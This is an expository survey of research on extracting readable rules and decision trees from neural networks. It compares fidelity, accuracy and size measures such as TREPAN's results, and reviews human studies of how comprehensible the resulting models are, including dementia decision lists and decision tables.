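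This is good evidence that discarding some of a network's behaviour can bring rules closer to the truth. It also shows why Zhou thought such rules were unsuitable for explaining the network. The network's small weights change its answers on new cases, and rules that omit those weights don't show the resulting errors.

### TREPAN against ordinary trees

TREPAN's trees were not more accurate on average than their networks in any of Craven's six classification tasks. He also compared the trees with C4.5 and with ID2-of-3+, his improved version of a tree learner that uses M-of-N tests. The second comparison matters because TREPAN also uses such tests, so its advantage over C4.5 might have come from the form of the tree and not from the network. The table gives the percentage of test examples that each method classified correctly.

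| Task | Network | TREPAN | C4.5 | ID2-of-3+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein coding | 94.1 | 93.1 | 90.4 | 91.9 |
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 83.2 | 74.6 | 76.2 |
| NETtalk | 87.2 | 83.9 | 80.9 | 85.3 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 87.4 | 85.0 | 82.7 |
| Telephone faults | 65.3 | 63.3 | 60.7 | 60.4 |
| Voting | 92.2 | 91.3 | 89.7 | 90.8 |

TREPAN was more accurate than both tree learners on every task except NETtalk. The advantage over both was statistically significant for protein coding, heart disease and telephone faults. On NETtalk it did significantly worse than ID2-of-3+, largely because the size of its trees was limited. TREPAN was significantly less accurate than the network on protein coding, NETtalk and telephone faults.

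Craven gave the competing methods a fair chance by using cross-validation within each training set to decide how heavily to prune their trees. But he had picked tasks that favoured networks, so his results show only that an extracted tree can keep much of a network's advantage, not how often networks have one.

The bounds show when high fidelity guarantees that TREPAN's tree is more accurate than C4.5's. The TREPAN tree's error is at most the network's error (e) plus the rate at which the tree and the network disagree (d), so the guarantee holds when the network's accuracy exceeds C4.5's by more than d. On heart disease, the network was 9.9 points more accurate than C4.5 and the tree disagreed with the network on 4.0% of patients, so the tree was certain to be more accurate than C4.5's. On the other five tasks, d was larger than the network's advantage, so the result depended on how often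 the tree was right when it disagreed with the network, which fidelity does not measure.

The exchange-rate study gave weaker results. The network predicted the direction correctly on 61.6% of the test days, TREPAN's tree on 60.6%, ID2-of-3+ on 59.3% and C4.5 on 52.8%. C4.5 did no better than predicting that the rate would move as it had the day before. None of these differences was significant at the 0.05 level, and TREPAN's tree was correct on only about three more days than ID2-of-3+.

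Craven also checked whether TREPAN had merely benefited from the network's choice of inputs. Training had cut the network's inputs from 69 to 20, so he gave the tree learners the same 20. C4.5 improved slightly, to 54.6%, and ID2-of-3+ fell to 57.4%. The choice of inputs probably doesn't account for TREPAN's result, though the check is not very sensitive with so few test days.

### When does extraction beat learning from the data?

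Ulf Johansson's research group at the University of Borås in Sweden took up the first of Zhou's goals. Johansson, Löfström and colleagues (2006) wrote in *Rule Extraction from Opaque Models* that the key criterion in predictive modelling "is always accuracy". On this view, extraction is worthwhile if it produces a readable model that is more accurate than one learned directly from the data.

Löfström and Johansson (2005), in *Predicting the Benefit of Rule Extraction*, tested this on 27 public data sets that were not chosen to favour networks. They randomly divided each data set 50 times and trained six models on each division, five built from neural networks and one a plain decision tree. They then ran the tree learner CART with the correct answers as labels and again with a model's answers. Because the learner was the same both times, any difference in accuracy had to come from the labels.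 They counted a data set as suitable for extraction if the tree trained on the model's labels was more accurate in more than half of the comparisons.

Only 6 of the 27 data sets were suitable when all six models counted, or 7 when the researchers recoded the inputs as yes/no features. These counts are a little harsh because one of the six models was itself a CART tree, which left little to gain. When only the model with the best validation score in each division counted, the numbers rose to 10 and 11, respectively. The researchers took this to mean that better models are better sources for rule extraction, which agrees with the bound, since a lower e allows a lower r at a given level of fidelity.

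They also tried to predict from simple features of a data set whether extraction would help. Extraction was more likely to help when the data set had many examples and inputs but few classes. They ran four versions of the experiment. In the version with recoded inputs and all models counted, the prediction was right for 25 of the 27 data sets, while always answering "unsuitable" was right for 20. In another version, the prediction did worse than always answering "unsuitable". They also used a different setting of the prediction program in each version, so the best result may be partly luck.

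Replacing the original labels with a network's answers can make extracted trees more accurate, which Dancey attributed to the removal of noise. Some labels in real data are errors or flukes, and an ordinary tree learner may add branches to fit them. A network that has not fitted them supplies smoother labels. On the heart-disease data, relabelling alone raised the trees' average accuracy from 77.0% to 82.0% and reduced their size from about 35 nodes to 26. It raised accuracy significantly on five of Dancey's twelve data sets. For all twelve, Dancey had looked for networks more accurate than C4.5.

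One of the twelve data sets, a simulated balance that tips left or right, contains no noise. Relabelling did not help there, because the network's 4% of errors could only add noise. Extra examples did help, and accuracy rose from 77.8% to 87.4% when Dancey generated four times as many examples as the original data contained and had the network label them. But on about half of the data sets, accuracy began to fall as the number of generated examples increased.

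Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm (2021), in *Pedagogical Rule Extraction to Learn Interpretable Models*, were more sceptical about generated examples. They reviewed 21 earlier methods that treat the model as a black box and found only five whose publications showed a gain in accuracy over learning rules directly from the data. Four of those publications set no limit on the size of the extracted rules, so part of the gain could have come from larger rule sets. The fifth used computer simulations in which the input distribution was already known.

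Their own experiments used 30 data sets, with only 100 or 400 training examples, and limited the size of the readable models. Under these conditions, most of the published ways of generating examples did not improve accuracy on average, but some generators that nobody had yet tried for rule extraction did.

The Borås group later found a use for extraction in which fidelity supports accuracy. *Obtaining accurate and comprehensible classifiers using oracle coaching* (Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues, 2012) considers situations in which the cases to be classified are already known, as when a company has a fixed list of customers to contact. An accurate but unreadable model labels those cases, and a readable model learns from the labels. The more closely the readable model matches the unreadable one on that list, the less accuracy it can lose there. Zhou, however, would have excluded fidelity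 from the evaluation when the goal was an accurate, readable model.

### One user with both purposes

In *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, Bewley (2020) firmly supported Zhou's division and saw "no coherent halfway point" between the two goals. If the readable model will replace the network, accuracy is what counts. Bewley called accuracy irrelevant and misleading when the network stays in use and the readable model serves to study it.

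But some users have both purposes at once. A clinic that runs the heart-disease network, for example, might print out TREPAN's tree so that doctors can check the network's reasoning and have something to follow when the computer is down. For the 43 or so patients whom both the network and the tree misdiagnose, the tree represents the network faithfully but is a bad guide to treatment. Correcting those branches would improve the guidance but make the tree less faithful to the network. Zhou's argument holds for these patients, because no single tree can serve both purposes. The clinic could keep the faithful tree for checking and a corrected copy for outages, but it would then have two trees to read and maintain.

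Choosing one score as the target when building the rules is no reason for either user to ignore the other. Accuracy is informative even when the only aim is to understand the network. For example, an auditor who knows only that the protein-coding tree has a fidelity of 94.1% cannot tell how many of the network's mistakes it copies, but can work out that it copies 58% of them once the accuracy of both the tree and the network is known.

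Fidelity is also useful to someone who wants accurate rules. Correct labels are often scarce, since they may require a laboratory test or years of follow-up, but the network can easily label new cases. If a labelled sample gives a good estimate of the network's error rate, e, a large unlabelled sample from the same population can be used to estimate d, the rate at which the rules disagree with the network. The rules' error rate is then at most e + d.

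Bewley was mainly concerned with agents, programs that act repeatedly in an environment, such as a controller that drives a simulated car. For agents, the two goals differ even more. There is usually no correct action to compare with, so the nearest equivalent of accuracy is how much reward the agent collects over time. There are also several measures of fidelity, because the test can use situations that the original agent meets, situations that its readable copy meets, or situations chosen because they matter most. Craven tested his elevator tree only while the network was in control, so its fidelity score is of the first kind.

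The examples Bewley collected show how poorly one measure can predict another. Coppens and colleagues (2019) trained trees to imitate an agent that played a Mario video game. As the trees grew, the reward they earned levelled off at about 30% below the agent's, and the last doubling in size brought no improvement. In Bewley's own work with driving programs, the largest trees chose the program's action in more than 99.9% of unseen test cases. Medium-sized trees imitated the program less exactly but were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

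## Does a smaller rule set mean a more comprehensible one?

Bewley's most faithful trees were also the largest. A very large tree may be no easier to understand than the network it copies, so researchers in the 1990s reported the size of their rule sets and trees alongside fidelity and accuracy, and took a smaller size to mean better comprehensibility. But there are several ways to count size, and which description is smaller can depend on the one used.

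### What researchers counted

The usual measures of a rule set's size were the number of rules and the number of antecedents, either in total or per rule. For a decision tree, Craven counted internal nodes and feature references. A test on a single feature counts as one reference, and an M-of-N test counts as N because it lists N conditions.

The five-input network from the first section has at least four exact descriptions:

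| Description | Rules or internal nodes | Antecedents or feature references |
|---|---|---|
| Three plain conjunctions | 3 | 9 |
| One rule with an M-of-N condition | 1 | 4 |
| Tree with single-feature tests | 6 | 6 |
| Tree with one M-of-N test | 2 | 4 |

All four have perfect fidelity, so the measures distinguish them only by size. The M-of-N versions are smaller by both counts, but the reader has to tally how many conditions hold, and neither count includes that work.

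### The psychology behind the counts

Towell and Shavlik called understandability "ill-defined" and assessed it in two steps. They first looked at the size of the whole rule set, and if it was small enough to be potentially readable, they checked whether individual rules meant anything. Craven admitted that measuring comprehensibility was problematic. He assumed that syntactic complexity is a good indicator of it, but only for descriptions in the same representation language and when other things are equal.

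Both works cited psychological research in support, but the experiments had little to do with reading rules. Towell and Shavlik cited *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) for their claim that the rules from both of their methods were "well within the limits of human comprehensibility". Much of Miller's paper is about how many values of a single quantity people can tell apart. In one experiment, listeners heard a tone and identified it by number. They made no mistakes when there were two or three possible tones, but often did when there were five or more. People could reliably distinguish about six pitches, five levels of loudness, four concentrations of salt, and 10 to 15 positions along a line.

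Miller wrote that the number seven applied to judgments of one dimension, and that people can easily identify hundreds of faces and thousands of words. The paper also covers immediate memory, whose limits people can stretch by grouping items into chunks. Miller suspected that the recurrence of seven was only "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". The limits on memory are more relevant to rules, but a person with a printed rule can look back at it.

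The other studies were closer to the subject. *A Study of Thinking* (1956), by Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin, investigated how people learn from examples what defines a category. Towell and Shavlik cited it for the claim that rules with many antecedents are hard to understand. They also cited a 1962 study by Ulric Neisser and Paul Weene for the claim that negated conditions add to the difficulty. Craven cited it too, as evidence that people prefer simple concepts.

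Neisser and Weene found that rules about the same two attributes could differ greatly in difficulty. For example, people learned "both are present" more easily than "both are present or neither is". This is evidence against judging comprehensibility by counts alone. But people in the study had to discover the rules from examples, which is a different task from following a written rule.

### Many short rules or a few long ones

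SUBSET extracted 322 rules with 1,582 antecedents (about five per rule) on the promoter task, and 364 rules with 1,072 antecedents (about three per rule) on splice junctions. When Towell and Shavlik plotted the sizes of the rule sets from several methods, SUBSET's were too large to fit on the chart. They judged readability against the human theory each network had started from, which had 14 rules for promoters. MofN's rule sets had fewer rules than these theories and about as many antecedents.

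MofN's rules had slightly more antecedents than SUBSET's and more negated conditions, and Towell and Shavlik acknowledged that a single SUBSET rule was often easier to understand. They still thought MofN's sets were usually easier to understand as a whole, because SUBSET produced so many rules and some were repetitive. They printed both methods' rules for one promoter network, nine from MofN and 36 from SUBSET. Keeping SUBSET to 36 rules meant restricting it so much that its rules misclassified about a quarter of the training examples. Three of the 36 rules together required only that two of three conditions hold.

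The rule counts for MofN leave out the arithmetic that some of its rules require. One of the nine rules adds 3.8 for each DNA base that matches one pattern and 3.0 for each that matches another, subtracts 3.0 for each that matches a third, and fires if the total exceeds 10. MofN tries to remove such weights in a final simplification step that can increase the number of rules, but Towell and Shavlik counted the rules before this step.

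They illustrated the step with a rule that has seven conditions and a threshold of 10. Conditions B, C, D and E are worth 5.1 each, and X, Y and Z are worth 3.5 each. Three rules without weights can replace it:

- 2-of-{B, C, D, E}
- 1-of-{B, C, D, E} and 2-of-{X, Y, Z}
- X and Y and Z

The reader no longer has to add up weights, but one rule with seven antecedents has become three rules with fourteen. Most people would probably find the longer version easier to understand. Plain conjunctions would take 19 rules and 51 antecedents, and would probably be no easier.

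Towell and Shavlik described the printed MofN rules as "somewhat murky", though far more comprehensible than the network's 3,000 links. They said the rules closely resemble weight matrices, a notation that biologists already used for DNA patterns. A biologist might therefore find even a long weighted rule easy to read because the notation is familiar.

### Nodes or feature references

Whether size is measured in internal nodes or feature references matters most when only some of the trees use M-of-N tests. C4.5 tests one feature at a time, so its trees have as many references as internal nodes. TREPAN and ID2-of-3+ can put a dozen conditions into one node. The table gives the average sizes of Craven's trees for the six classification tasks.

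| Task | C4.5: nodes and references | ID2-of-3+: nodes | ID2-of-3+: references | TREPAN: nodes | TREPAN: references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein coding | 153.3 | 63.3 | 344.3 | 9.0 | 70.5 |
| Heart disease | 15.5 | 13.0 | 37.2 | 10.7 | 24.4 |
| NETtalk | 87.8 | 137.0 | 258.0 | 26.2 | 68.8 |
| Promoters | 7.0 | 13.2 | 41.3 | 11.7 | 105.5 |
| Telephone faults | 35.0 | 215.0 | 475.5 | 9.5 | 26.3 |
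| Voting | 11.2 | 7.1 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 29.7 |

The thesis gives two figures for ID2-of-3+'s references on telephone faults, 109.9 and 475.5. Only the second is possible, because a tree with 215 internal nodes must have at least 215 references.

TREPAN's trees had fewer nodes and fewer references than C4.5's for protein coding, NETtalk and telephone faults. For heart disease, they had fewer nodes but more references. For promoters, the trees did not differ much in nodes, with 11.7 for TREPAN and 7.0 for C4.5, but TREPAN's had fifteen times as many references. TREPAN's advantage in accuracy on this task was not statistically significant, so a biologist who wanted a readable classifier could reasonably have chosen C4.5's tree.

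Craven found it hard to see broad trends in these figures and concluded that the extracted trees were generally as comprehensible as those learned from the data. That conclusion is fair given the node counts, but the reference counts make it hard to defend for the promoters data set.

TREPAN had a much clearer advantage in the exchange-rate study. Its tree had 5 internal nodes and 14 references. C4.5's tree had 103 of each, or 53 of each when C4.5 was given only the inputs the network had kept. ID2-of-3+'s tree had 78 nodes and 303 references, and grew to 103 nodes and 358 references with the smaller set of inputs.

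A change to the learning program can improve one count and worsen the other. ID2-of-3+ uses a significance test to stop its M-of-N tests from growing too long. When Craven removed this check, its NETtalk trees shrank from 137 nodes to 66, but their references rose from 258 to 630. Reporting only nodes would have made the trees look about half the size.

### The protein-coding tree

An example TREPAN tree in the appendix to Craven's thesis has only two internal nodes. It predicts whether a stretch of bacterial DNA codes for a protein. Its features are the 64 codons, the three-letter sequences that a cell reads in turn when it builds a protein. Each condition requires a particular codon to be either present in the stretch or absent from it.

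The first test checks whether at least 11 of 13 conditions hold. If not, the tree predicts "noncoding". Otherwise, a second test checks whether at least 14 of another 28 conditions hold. The tree predicts "noncoding" if they do and "coding" if they don't. It has two tests and 41 feature references, both below the average for this task.

The first test translates into 78 plain conjunctions, one for each way to choose 11 conditions from 13. The second translates into 40,116,600, one for each way to choose 14 from 28. A full set of rules for the answer "coding" is larger still, because a stretch must satisfy at least 11 conditions in the first test and violate at least 15 in the second. There are 78 × 37,442,160 ways to choose these, which gives about 2.9 billion conjunctions of 26 conditions each.

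The conjunctions are impossible to read, and the two-node version is also hard. Eleven of the 13 conditions in the first test and half of those in the second are negated, so the reader has to count absent codons as well as present ones. Some stretches are quick to classify, since three failed conditions are enough to fail the first test. But to confirm that a stretch is "coding", the reader must check at least 26 conditions. Someone could do this correctly many times without learning what distinguishes coding DNA.

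Parts of the tree would make sense to a biologist. Three conditions in the first test require that TAA, TAG and TGA be absent. These are the stop codons, which mark the end of a protein and so shouldn't appear in the middle of a coding stretch. But a stretch can fail two conditions and still pass the test, so the tree can label it "coding" even if it contains two of the three stop codons. The biologist might well find this harder to accept than the number of conditions.

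### Trading size against fidelity

A smaller tree usually has to leave out some of what the network does. Craven plotted fidelity against the number of internal nodes and found the clearest trade-off on NETtalk and another on heart disease. On promoters and telephone faults, a user could choose a much smaller tree with almost no loss of fidelity. The same was true in the exchange-rate study, where keeping only the first test would have cut the tree from 14 references to 10.

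Craven left it to the user to decide how much fidelity to give up for a shorter tree. The curves help with this choice when the user is comparing stages of the same tree, but are less helpful for deciding whether to use M-of-N tests at all. In most tasks, trees with such tests had higher fidelity than trees with the same number of single-feature nodes, but Craven warned that the comparison did not control for the length of the tests.

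If he had plotted fidelity against feature references instead, the M-of-N trees would have looked larger. In the main experiments, TREPAN's trees had about nine references per node on promoters and fewer than three on telephone faults. The advantage of M-of-N tests might therefore have shrunk a good deal on promoters, where it had been greatest.

### Freitas's objections

In *Comprehensible Classification Models* (2014), the computer scientist Alex Freitas criticised using size to measure comprehensibility. One of his objections was that size reflects only a model's form, not the meaning of its conditions.

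Craven's appendix contains a good example, although Freitas did not use it. A tree for heart disease classifies a patient as "okay" if at least four of the ten conditions in its first test hold. The ten include high fasting blood sugar and typical angina, a kind of chest pain associated with heart disease. A doctor would expect both to count towards "disease". Replacing high blood sugar with normal blood sugar would make the test more sensible to a doctor but leave every size count unchanged. The oddity may come from the network, in which case the tree has usefully exposed it, but a doctor could not detect it from the size counts.

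The small exchange-rate tree has a different problem, because two of its features are described only as functions of the mark-dollar exchange rate. A trader could read the tree's 14 references in a minute, but couldn't say what it had found without knowing what those functions are.

Freitas also objected to using total size to judge how comprehensible an ordered rule list is. A program checks the rules from the top and applies the first one that matches, so each later rule has the unstated condition that no earlier rule matched. He therefore favoured counting the conditions someone has to read to understand each decision.

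Suppose a list has three rules with two, three and four conditions, in that order. A reader who checks every condition reads two if the first rule fires, five if the second does and nine if the third does. If the rules decide 70%, 20% and 10% of cases, the reader checks an average of 3.3 conditions per case. If the proportions are reversed, the average is 7.5, although the list still has three rules and nine conditions.

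Counting conditions per case can also reverse a comparison between trees. C4.5's protein-coding trees had 153 internal nodes on average, but each example passes through only the nodes on its own path, which would mean seven or eight single-feature tests in a well-balanced tree of that size. The two-node TREPAN tree requires at least 26 conditions for every stretch it classifies as coding. C4.5's trees were probably less balanced, with some longer paths, but they may well have been easier to use for explaining a single decision.

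Total size matters more to an engineer who has to approve the network before anyone uses it, because the engineer must read every path or rule.

### What can be said for counting

Size is easy to measure. The comparison on the six classification tasks produced 162 trees, from 54 training sets and three tree-building programs. Asking doctors, biologists and telephone engineers to study them all would have been a large project, whereas a program can count their nodes instantly. Two researchers who agree on what to count will also get the same number for the same tree, though they might disagree about whether a rule is unclear.

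A rule count also works well as a first filter, which is how Towell and Shavlik used it. We don't need an experiment to know that a biologist will struggle with 322 rules, whatever their content. A set of nine rules passes the filter, but someone still has to read them to judge whether they are comprehensible.

Size comparisons are most reliable between successive trees from a single TREPAN run. Each new tree contains the previous one, so moving to a smaller tree never adds a condition to any path, and the total and per-case counts agree. Craven's restriction to a single representation language helps only a little in other cases. TREPAN and ID2-of-3+ both use M-of-N tests, yet on promoters TREPAN's trees had slightly fewer nodes and more than twice as many references.

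Comparing either program with C4.5 requires deciding how much harder an M-of-N test is than a test on one feature. Counting nodes means assuming that a 4-of-10 test is no harder than a single-feature test, and counting references means assuming that it is as hard as ten, but neither assumption came from watching people use the trees.

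## What happened when people were asked to read and use the rules?

Craven judged the readability of his trees by their size, and Towell and Shavlik relied on size and their own reading of the rules. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997) complained in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases* that most work on understandable rules equated size with comprehensibility. They remarked that a 1996 paper on producing "more comprehensible" models could just as well have been described as a paper on producing smaller ones, and they gave Craven's thesis as another example of the focus on concise descriptions.

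Pazzani wrote in 2000 that no study had shown "that people find smaller models more comprehensible" (quoted in Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019, *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*). Kliegr (2017, *Effect of Cognitive Biases on Human Understanding of Rule-Based Machine Learning Models*) dates the first experiment on the question to 2011, 23 years after Gallant's first extraction routine.

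Rule extraction researchers knew their work was not catching on. Craven and Shavlik (1999), in *Rule Extraction: Where Do We Go from Here?*, wrote that after nearly a decade of active research the technology had had less impact than it should have, and urged the field to turn to several "commonly overlooked issues". Diederich, Tickle and Geva (2010), in *Quo Vadis?*, wrote that data-mining tools still generally left rule extraction out. They counted a lack of evaluation techniques among the obstacles and welcomed a newer view of extraction as an interactive process involving the user. *Introduction to Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016) still noted a lack of research based on surveys of users.

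There were a few exceptions in the 1990s, mostly in medicine, though the doctors read models learned directly from data, not rules extracted from a network. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, Igor Kononenko found in 1993 that medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules because they were too short. The experts preferred a display that weighted every attribute and sorted the attributes into those for and against the diagnosis. Kliegr cites a similar 1998 report from Nada Lavrač that physicians often disliked automatically pruned trees, because a tree with so few parameters described the patient too poorly to support a reliable decision.

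### Thirty-two decision lists for dementia

The most informative of these early studies is by Pazzani and colleagues, who wanted to use records from an Alzheimer's disease registry to separate mildly impaired patients from normal ones. The data were each patient's age, sex, years of education and scores on the individual questions of two standard screening tests. In one question, for example, the patient has to recall a name and address several minutes after hearing them. Doctors normally add up the scores and compare the total with a threshold.

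In the group's earlier work, decision trees, rules, neural networks and other methods had all been more accurate than this threshold, and none was much better than the rest. That left the group free to choose rules or trees for their readability. But the rules were odd. Their rule-learning program, FOCL, produced this list from 300 patient records:

1. If the patient has more than 5 years of education, does not know the date and does not know the name of a nearby street, then normal.
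2. Otherwise, if the patient needed more than 2 repetitions to recite the address and is over 86, then normal.
3. Otherwise, if the patient has more than 9 years of education and made fewer than 2 mistakes recalling the address, then normal.
4. Otherwise, impaired.

Four of the seven conditions are reversed, so that not knowing the date, not knowing the street, needing many repetitions and being very old all count as signs of health. The list would still score as highly comprehensible on every size measure from the previous section.

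Pazzani and colleagues gave two reasons why a learning program picks such conditions. By the time the program adds the last conditions to a rule, only a few examples are left, so a coincidence can look informative. Often several conditions are also about equally informative, and the program has no basis for preferring the one that makes sense. They cited an earlier search that found more than 25,000 decision trees consistent with the same 20 training examples. About 20 of these, on average, had five tests or fewer.

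To fix this, they specified which way each variable should count. More errors and greater age could only be evidence of impairment, and more education could only be evidence against it. FOCL then ignored any condition that broke one of these restrictions, which are called monotonicity constraints.

Over 50 random divisions of the data, the constrained lists classified 90.7% of test patients correctly, compared with 90.6% for the unconstrained lists. The lists were also similar in length, averaging 4.30 conditions with constraints and 4.65 without. The unconstrained lists averaged 2.13 conditions that contradicted medical knowledge, which the constraints prevented. When the researchers reversed all the constraints, so that FOCL had to count errors as signs of health, accuracy fell significantly, though only to 88.1%.

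Shortening the rules had helped, but not enough. Before FOCL's final simplification step, its lists had 18.63 conditions on average, of which 12.13 contradicted what a neurologist would expect. The step removed about three-quarters of the conditions, but almost half of those left still contradicted those expectations.

Pazzani and colleagues then printed 16 constrained and 16 unconstrained lists on separate sheets and showed them in random order to two neurologists. The neurologists rated each list from 0 to 10 on how willing they would be to follow it when screening patients. The first had worked on the project for about a year and knew its aim, while the second had no connection with it.

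| | Neurologist 1 | Neurologist 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, unconstrained lists | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| Average rating, constrained lists | 5.56 | 2.38 |
| Strength of correlation between rating and number of violations | 0.433 | 0.623 |
| Strength of correlation between rating and number of conditions | 0.208 | 0.020 |
| Strength of correlation between rating and number of rules | 0.278 | 0.011 |

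Both neurologists rated the constrained lists significantly higher, and their ratings were each more closely related to the number of violations than to either measure of size. The outside neurologist's ratings had almost no relation to size.

The study used only two neurologists, and one of them knew what the researchers hoped to find. The comparison with size is also weaker evidence against the size proxy than it seems, because all 32 lists had gone through the simplification step and were short. The neurologists never saw a list of 100 conditions, which they might have rejected for its length. The study does show that among short lists, whether the conditions make sense matters much more than a small difference in their number.

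The second neurologist's average of 2.38 is still very low, so removing the contradictions did not make the lists acceptable. One rule in a constrained list that the researchers printed suggests why. It classifies anyone with more than 17 years of education as normal, however badly they did on the tests. The rule satisfies the constraint on education, but a neurologist could hardly follow it.

People can also understand a rule and still be unwilling to follow it. The neurologists presumably understood that the first list treated not knowing the date as a sign of health, and disliked it for that reason. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 2001 follow-up in which experts again found rules that respected such constraints more acceptable.

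In *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective*, Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues (2011) called agreement with prior knowledge "justifiability" and listed it as a third criterion beside accuracy and comprehensibility. They proposed a way to measure it and tried the measure on credit scoring and on predicting which customers would leave a company. Separating justifiability from comprehensibility makes sense, because a reader usually has to understand a rule before noticing that it contradicts what they know.

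The constraints had no drawback for Pazzani and colleagues because they only wanted a good classifier. When rules are extracted from a network, however, constraints can reduce fidelity. A monotonicity constraint would have removed the odd blood-sugar condition from Craven's heart-disease tree and probably pleased a cardiologist. But if high blood sugar makes the network less likely to predict heart disease, the tree would leave out what the cardiologist most needs to know before relying on the network.

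### Testing understanding by use

If willingness is a poor test of understanding, researchers can instead have people apply the rules and count their mistakes. Stephen Muggleton and colleagues did this in 2018, and Fürnkranz and colleagues used the idea to define one model as more comprehensible than another, for a given task, if a person makes fewer mistakes applying it to new examples drawn at random from that task. Muggleton's group also measured how long people spent inspecting a definition, and whether they could recognise what it meant and give it a suitable name.

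Passing the naming test takes more understanding than avoiding mistakes does. Two biologists might both reach the right leaf of the protein-coding tree every time, but one who could also name the pattern would have understood more.

A model that gives the same answer every time would also do best on a count of mistakes, since nobody can apply it wrongly. So the count is useful only alongside a measure of how good the rules are, which for extracted rules means fidelity or accuracy.

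The two can be combined. Let f be the fidelity of the rules and q the share of cases in which a reader applies them correctly. On a task with two classes, the reader's answer matches the network's in two situations: the rules match the network and the reader applies them correctly, or the rules differ from the network and the reader makes a slip. If the reader's slips are unrelated to the places where the rules go wrong, the reader matches the network with probability

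fq + (1 − f)(1 − q).

TREPAN's protein-coding trees had a fidelity of 94.1%. If a biologist applied such a tree correctly 90% of the time, the biologist's answer would match the network's in 0.941 × 0.90 + 0.059 × 0.10 = 85.3% of cases. A simpler tree with a fidelity of only 90%, applied correctly 98% of the time, would raise this to 88.4%, so the less faithful tree would give the biologist a better idea of what the network does. The rates of correct application are invented because Craven did not measure them. Without such measurements, his plots of fidelity against tree size cannot show which size would serve a reader best.

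In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed sorting evaluations into three kinds. In an application-grounded evaluation, real users carry out their real task with the model's help. A human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task, which makes it cheaper and easier to control. A functionally grounded evaluation uses a proxy, such as the number of nodes in a tree, instead of people. Nearly all the work on rule extraction in the 1990s was functionally grounded. The dementia study came closest to being application-grounded, because it gave neurologists rules for their own field, but they only gave ratings and did not screen any patients. The controlled experiments of the 2010s were human-grounded.

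### Tables, trees and rules

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared four formats: decision trees, ordinary if-then rules, decision tables and oblique rules. The conditions in oblique rules test a weighted sum of several features, rather like the weighted rules that MofN produced before its last step.

A decision table sets out the conditions in a grid. Kliegr illustrates the format with a decision about whether to play outside:

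| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | sunny | sunny | cloudy | rain | rain |
| Humidity | high | normal | any | any | any |
| Wind | any | any | any | strong | weak |
| Play? | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

Exactly one column applies to any given day. The same model can be written as five rules with nine conditions or as a tree with three internal nodes.

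Huysmans and colleagues tested business students who had never used any of the formats. The students had three kinds of task, according to Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*: classifying an example, checking whether a model agreed with a statement, and deciding whether two models were equivalent. Huysmans and colleagues recorded whether each answer was right, how long it took and how confident the student was. Decision tables did significantly better than the other formats on all three measures, and in a vote at the end, the students clearly preferred tables for ease of use.

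Confidence is worth recording separately, because a reader who is confidently wrong about a diagnostic rule may do more harm than one who hesitates. In this experiment, both measures happened to favour the same format.

The result is awkward for rule extraction, which had concentrated on rules and trees. Doctors or engineers might not also do best with tables, since people who have used decision trees for years may read them faster. But the format clearly matters, and the usual counts were not designed to measure its effect.

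Kliegr reports that students also gave more wrong answers, took longer to respond and were less confident when the models were larger. This is the best early support for judging comprehensibility by size. A later paper by Fernando Otero and Alex Freitas cited the same experiment as evidence that comprehensibility tends to increase with size, but Kliegr shows that this is a misreading. Fürnkranz and colleagues caution that the relationship with size was weaker in parts of the study, and that the published account omits how much the students knew about the subjects of the models.

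Kliegr also describes a 2016 experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues that compared ordered rule lists with unordered sets, in which each rule can be read by itself. Participants answered questions about the rules and described the classes in their own words, and human judges marked the descriptions. The unordered sets were easier to interpret, which fits Freitas's point about the unstated conditions in ordered lists.

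### Ninety-eight questions about animals

Piltaver and colleagues looked more closely at decision trees. They wanted a subject that every participant already knew, so they used a data set of 101 animals in seven classes, such as mammals and reptiles. The features include whether an animal has feathers, lays eggs or lives in water. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves, and each test in a tree had two to four possible outcomes.

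There were 98 questions. Sixty-nine people answered those in the first task and 52 answered all of them. The 52 consisted of 26 computing students, 19 data-mining experts and 7 other specialists in information technology. The researchers varied the order of the questions from person to person so that practice would not favour any particular tree. Four of the tasks had right and wrong answers:

| Task | What participants did | Correct answers | Mean time |
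|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Find the class the tree gives an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Explain | Find which features would have to change for the animal to fall into another class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Validate | Check whether the tree agrees with a statement about animals | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Discover | Find a property that is unusual for a class, such as being a flightless bird | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

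Nearly everyone found it easy to follow a path through a tree, but getting new information out of it was harder, even though the trees were small and the subject was elementary. Craven wanted readable models partly because they could help people make discoveries, and these results suggest that testing classification alone would make trees look more useful for this than they are.

The gap between experts and students also depended on the task. The two groups did equally well at validation. On classification, the experts were right 99% of the time and the students made about three times as many errors, though still very few. The experts scored 96% on the explanation task and 89% on the discovery task, while the students scored 83% and 64%. Piltaver and colleagues warned that studies using only students could give biased results, and the experiment by Huysmans and colleagues used only students.

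The property of the tree that mattered most was question depth, which is how far down the tree a reader must go to answer a particular question. Researchers had usually overlooked it. On the classification task, Piltaver and colleagues made 18 comparisons in which only question depth changed. Greater depth significantly increased the time taken in 13 of them and the rated difficulty in 16. It did not affect accuracy, probably because the questions were so easy that the few mistakes were slips. On the other tasks, accuracy tended to fall with depth, but the effect was not statistically significant.

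People also took longer and had more difficulty with trees that had more leaves, the usual measure of a tree's size, but only when the questions were not trivial. A reader who needs only the first two tests can ignore the rest of the tree. The experiment therefore supports Freitas's proposal to count the conditions a reader has to check per case, when the purpose is to explain individual decisions. One of the two new measures that Piltaver and colleagues suggested, a weighted sum of leaf depths, follows the same idea.

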